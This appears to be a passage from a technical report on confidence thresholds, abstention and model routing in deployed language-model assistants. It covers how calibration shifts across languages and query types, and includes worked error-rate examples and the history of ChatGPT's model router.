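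*HalluPrism* (2026) compared matched corrections with one general correction for every question, using models that answer questions about images. Its router chose each matched correction for the likely source of error, based on how the answer changed when the input changed. Accuracy was 75.9% with matched corrections, slightly better than the 75.7% with the general one, but it was 76.6% with no correction at all. Both policies made some right answers wrong, a problem that also limits the benefit of interrupting agents.

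*TwinCheck* (2026) reports a clearer gain, from an agent system that replaced one proposed action in 71 of 320 runs. The replacements turned 37 failures into successes, raising the success rate from 47% to 58%. The system did not intervene in any of the 149 runs that would have succeeded without it. This gain came from choosing when to intervene, and the results don't show whether different failures needed different remedies.

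## Does the routing still work after release?

A developer tests a router on a fixed set of queries, with one version of each model, one set of documents and one group of reviewers. After release, all four can change. The mix of queries changes when a company takes over another firm and staff start asking about contracts that were rare in the test. People also adapt, for example by rewording questions that the assistant has declined. If the search still finds the old expenses policy after a new one replaces it, the assistant can give an outdated answer with the same confidence as before. Reviewers tire, leave or take on other work, which changes how much an escalation helps.

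The supplier may also change the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give two examples. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings and, by accident, that of a third, which it restored on 4 February. On 11 March, it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations on newer models. After changes like these, a confidence threshold fitted to the old behavior may no longer be suitable, and a developer who chose a model with a 20-task pilot would have to repeat the pilot.

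### Do confidence scores and thresholds carry over to new queries?

A change of language often lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models in English and 13 other languages. In English, confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. In the other languages, models were overconfident in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. The size of the effect depended on the task.

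| Task | Fall in accuracy outside English | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Inference | 5.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Reasoning | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Confidence also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.889 in English. These changes are modest, but they could still push errors past a strict limit. On knowledge questions, confidence fell 3.2 points less than accuracy. If the same gap applied to answers above a threshold set to allow 5% errors, about 8% of those answers would be wrong.

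Adjusting the confidence scale separately for each language, using 500 marked items, cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English adjustment overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

Calibration can also suffer on new kinds of question, as it did with Xi and colleagues' probe. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods that calibrate confidence from agreement among answers, without marked questions. When the language group changed, one method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant that had done well on familiar questions did worse than raw token probabilities when the type of maths problem changed. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that models trained on maths to state their confidence both before and after reasoning were better calibrated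 on GPQA and TriviaQA than models trained to state it once.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied them to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the Qwen and Gemma models, the system declined every ARC Challenge question. According to the study, the developer needs labeled examples of the new questions.

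In the same study, the system also declined every question when it was moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA. The study's explanation is that the two datasets differ, but the system still declined everything when its threshold was set using only marked TriviaQA questions, so the move can't be the whole explanation. The error limit may have been too strict for that confidence score.

Routers that choose among models have similar trouble, although *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) notes that many studies test them only on familiar kinds of query. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three kinds of task absent from their training. RouterDC averaged 44.6% and GraphRouter 52.5%, while always using the largest model averaged 64.5%. On one of the three tasks, both routers did worse than the smallest model.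 The study's own router averaged 66.1%, but its lead over the largest model came entirely from that task.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that when cost was ignored, no router it tested beat the best single model on new kinds of query. A router may still save money in such cases. In the bandit study, RouterDC cost about a quarter as much as the largest model across familiar and new tasks, but was much less accurate.

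### How can an unchanged threshold double the error rate?

Suppose the developer of the policy assistant sets a threshold at which 5% of the returned answers are wrong. The assistant is overconfident about contracts from a firm the company took over, so 14% of its returned answers about them are wrong, compared with 4% for routine questions. Answers about these contracts make up 10% of the returned answers during the test, but 60% after the company opens the assistant to all of that firm's staff.

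| Per 1,000 returned answers | Routine | Wrong | Old contracts | Wrong | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 900 | 36 | 100 | 14 | 50 (5%) |
| After the change | 400 | 16 | 600 | 84 | 100 (10%) |

The error rate has doubled, although the assistant is as accurate on each kind of question as before. If the threshold lets through the same share of both kinds, the assistant also declines as often as before, so tracking how often it declines would not reveal the problem.

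Marking a random sample of returned answers can reveal a rise in the error rate. A sample of about 185 answers gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. About 9 of the 185 would be wrong at the old rate, and 18 or 19 at the new one. If the sample shows a rise, the developer could raise the threshold for everyone or set a separate one for old contracts.

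### What is missing from the logs?

Marking the answers an assistant returns doesn't show whether it was right to withhold the others, and the operator rarely learns whether a withheld answer would have been correct. Suppose the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of those wrong. If 120 of the 200 withheld answers were also wrong, abstaining prevented 120 of the 160 errors. If only 10 were wrong, it prevented 10 errors and withheld 190 correct answers. In both cases, the logs show 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5%.

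Deferral hides outcomes in a similar way. If the router sends a query straight to a stronger model and the answer is right, the operator doesn't know whether the cheaper model would also have been right. The operator therefore can't tell from these answers whether deferral is preventing many mistakes or only adding expense.

Retraining a router on its own logs can preserve its mistakes. If it always declines questions about pensions, the logs will contain no evidence that a newer model can answer them. The router in the bandit study learned only from the result of the model it chose. That is closer to the information available in a live service than a benchmark that includes every model's result. To learn this way after release, a router must sometimes try an action other than the one it predicts will work best.

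### How many queries should bypass the router?

One remedy is to exempt a small random share of queries from routing. The system handles these with a fixed policy, such as returning the cheap model's first answer, and a person grades the answers. Random selection makes the exempt queries comparable with the rest. In a 2% sample, each exempt query represents about 50 similar ones.

Exempt answers reach real users, so the operator should exempt only queries where a mistake would do little harm, which means the results apply only to low-risk queries. For riskier queries, the system can generate an answer without showing it to the user, and a reviewer can grade it. The grade shows whether the answer was right, but not how the user would have reacted to it.

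To compare the error rates of exempt and routed queries, the operator needs about this many marked queries in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies the formula to a service with 20,000 low-risk queries a month, where 10% of first answers are wrong.

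| Error rate with the router | Marked queries in each group | Exempt share, result in one month | Exempt share, result in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 7% | 1,350 | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| 9% | 13,500 | 68% | 5.6% |

A 2% exemption is enough to check within about a month whether the router still halves the error rate. Confirming a reduction from 10% to 9% would take almost three years, and the models would have changed several times by then. A small service may therefore be unable to tell whether a router with a slight advantage still has it, which favours a simpler fixed policy.

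### Can abstention serve some groups worse?

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy for one group declines. Suppose the policy assistant receives 900 questions from full-time staff and 100 from part-time staff. It tends to answer as if everyone works full time, so on questions about part-time staff, its wrong answers often have high confidence and its right answers low confidence. The developer then sets a threshold that withholds 200 answers.

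| Staff | Right before, of all questions | Answers returned after | Right after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 810 of 900 | 750 | 730 | 90% | 97% |
| Part time | 60 of 100 | 50 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 870 of 1,000 | 800 | 750 | 87% | 94% |

Average accuracy rises by 7 points, but part-time staff get fewer answers, and a larger share of those are wrong. A group's accuracy falls when the threshold withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

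In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones and colleagues found that abstaining can widen existing differences in accuracy between groups even as it raises average accuracy. Abstaining could still work well when the model was equally accurate for every group beforehand. They measured accuracy only on the answered cases and left for later work whether it is fair to answer a larger share of cases for some groups than for others. Both accuracy and coverage matter to the part-time staff in the example, who lose half of their answers while full-time staff lose a sixth.

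More recent results show that models are often less accurate outside English, but their confidence doesn't fall as much. A single confidence threshold for every language would therefore tend to expose speakers of other languages to more errors. *Lost in Translation* measured confidence and accuracy but didn't follow what happened to users of a deployed system.

A developer should measure coverage and errors separately for each group, which takes deliberate sampling. If a tenth of queries come from part-time staff, an ordinary random sample needs about 1,850 marked answers to include 185 from them. Sampling their queries more heavily gives the same 185 with far fewer marked answers overall.

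### What happened to the router in ChatGPT?

OpenAI released a router to a very large number of users with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users no longer had to choose from a list of models, because the system switched automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models, though switching doesn't reveal mistakes that users fail to notice.

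Complaints soon followed. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) traces much of the anger to the router. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists a malfunctioning switcher among the problems at launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost models they preferred and disliked having an invisible system choose for them. Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, and restored the older GPT-4o for paying users.

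On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the change affected hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI said they preferred the standard chat experience. Soon after the router's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that it increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a more expensive plan.

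Paying users kept the router longer. In mid-2026, the fast setting could still switch to reasoning for complex requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains how to turn this off. OpenAI retired this automatic switching for its Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026, except for switches made for safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users of these plans now choose how long the model thinks, and business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking.

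Automatic selection has since returned in another product. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, will choose a model for each task and can combine several.

### Do these products route by predicted error?

Product routers serve several purposes, and only some involve predicting a mistake. For example, ChatGPT switches to a smaller model when a user reaches a message limit, regardless of the chance of error. This saves computing capacity but may make the next answer worse.

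Routing for sensitive content depends on the subject. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the system switched models one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). By then, the routing covered sensitive and emotional topics more broadly, as The Decoder also reported.

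The best model for handling conversations that showed signs of distress changed within weeks. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated its fast model and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI began sending them to the fast model, which could respond sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. That figure measures the effect of updating the model, not the effect of routing.

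Automatic switching to longer reasoning comes closer to routing by predicted error, since harder questions are more likely to need it. ChatGPT's Fast answers feature, introduced in April 2026, uses confidence directly, giving a quick reply when the question needs no personal information and ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready.

OpenAI's launch announcement and release notes don't compare either feature's error rate with that of a fixed policy on the same queries. Altman's figures show that the router changed how often people used reasoning, but they don't show how many more correct answers people got. The later removals don't show that the router predicted badly, because OpenAI attributed them to users' preferences and choice.

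### What should an operator measure?

An operator can judge the whole system by the share of all queries that produce correct results, the share that produce harmful errors, the delay and the cost. The operator needs to compare each figure with that of a fixed policy that costs the same. The cost should include drafts, confidence estimates, human reviews and marking samples.

If no fixed policy costs the same as the router, the router can be compared with a random mix of two fixed policies that does. Suppose a cheap model costs $10 per 1,000 queries and answers in 2 seconds, while a stronger one costs $50 and answers in 12 seconds. Out of 1,000 queries, the cheap model gets 800 right and makes 40 harmful errors, while the stronger one gets 900 right and makes 20. A router that drafts every answer with the cheap model and passes a fifth of the queries to the stronger one costs $20. Sending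 a random quarter of the queries straight to the stronger model and the rest to the cheap one also costs $20.

| Per 1,000 queries | Router | Random mix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 780 | 825 |
| Harmful errors | 12 | 35 |
| Other errors | 48 | 140 |
| Declined | 160 | 0 |
| Average delay | 4.4 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Longest delay | 14 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Cost | $20 | $20 |

The router is 93% accurate on the queries it answers, compared with 82.5% for the random mix. It gives 45 fewer correct answers in total, but it also makes 23 fewer harmful errors and 92 fewer minor ones. Even if the minor errors did no harm, the router would be the better choice whenever preventing a harmful error was worth more than about two correct answers.
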